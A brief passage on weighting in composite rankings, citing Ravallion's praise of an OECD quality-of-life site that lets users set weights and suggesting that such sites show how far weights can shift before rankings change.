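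An interactive version could let readers choose the weights. Ravallion praises an OECD website that does this for countries' quality of life. Companies would advertise the weights that ranked them highest, so the site should also show how much the weights can change before the ranking does.
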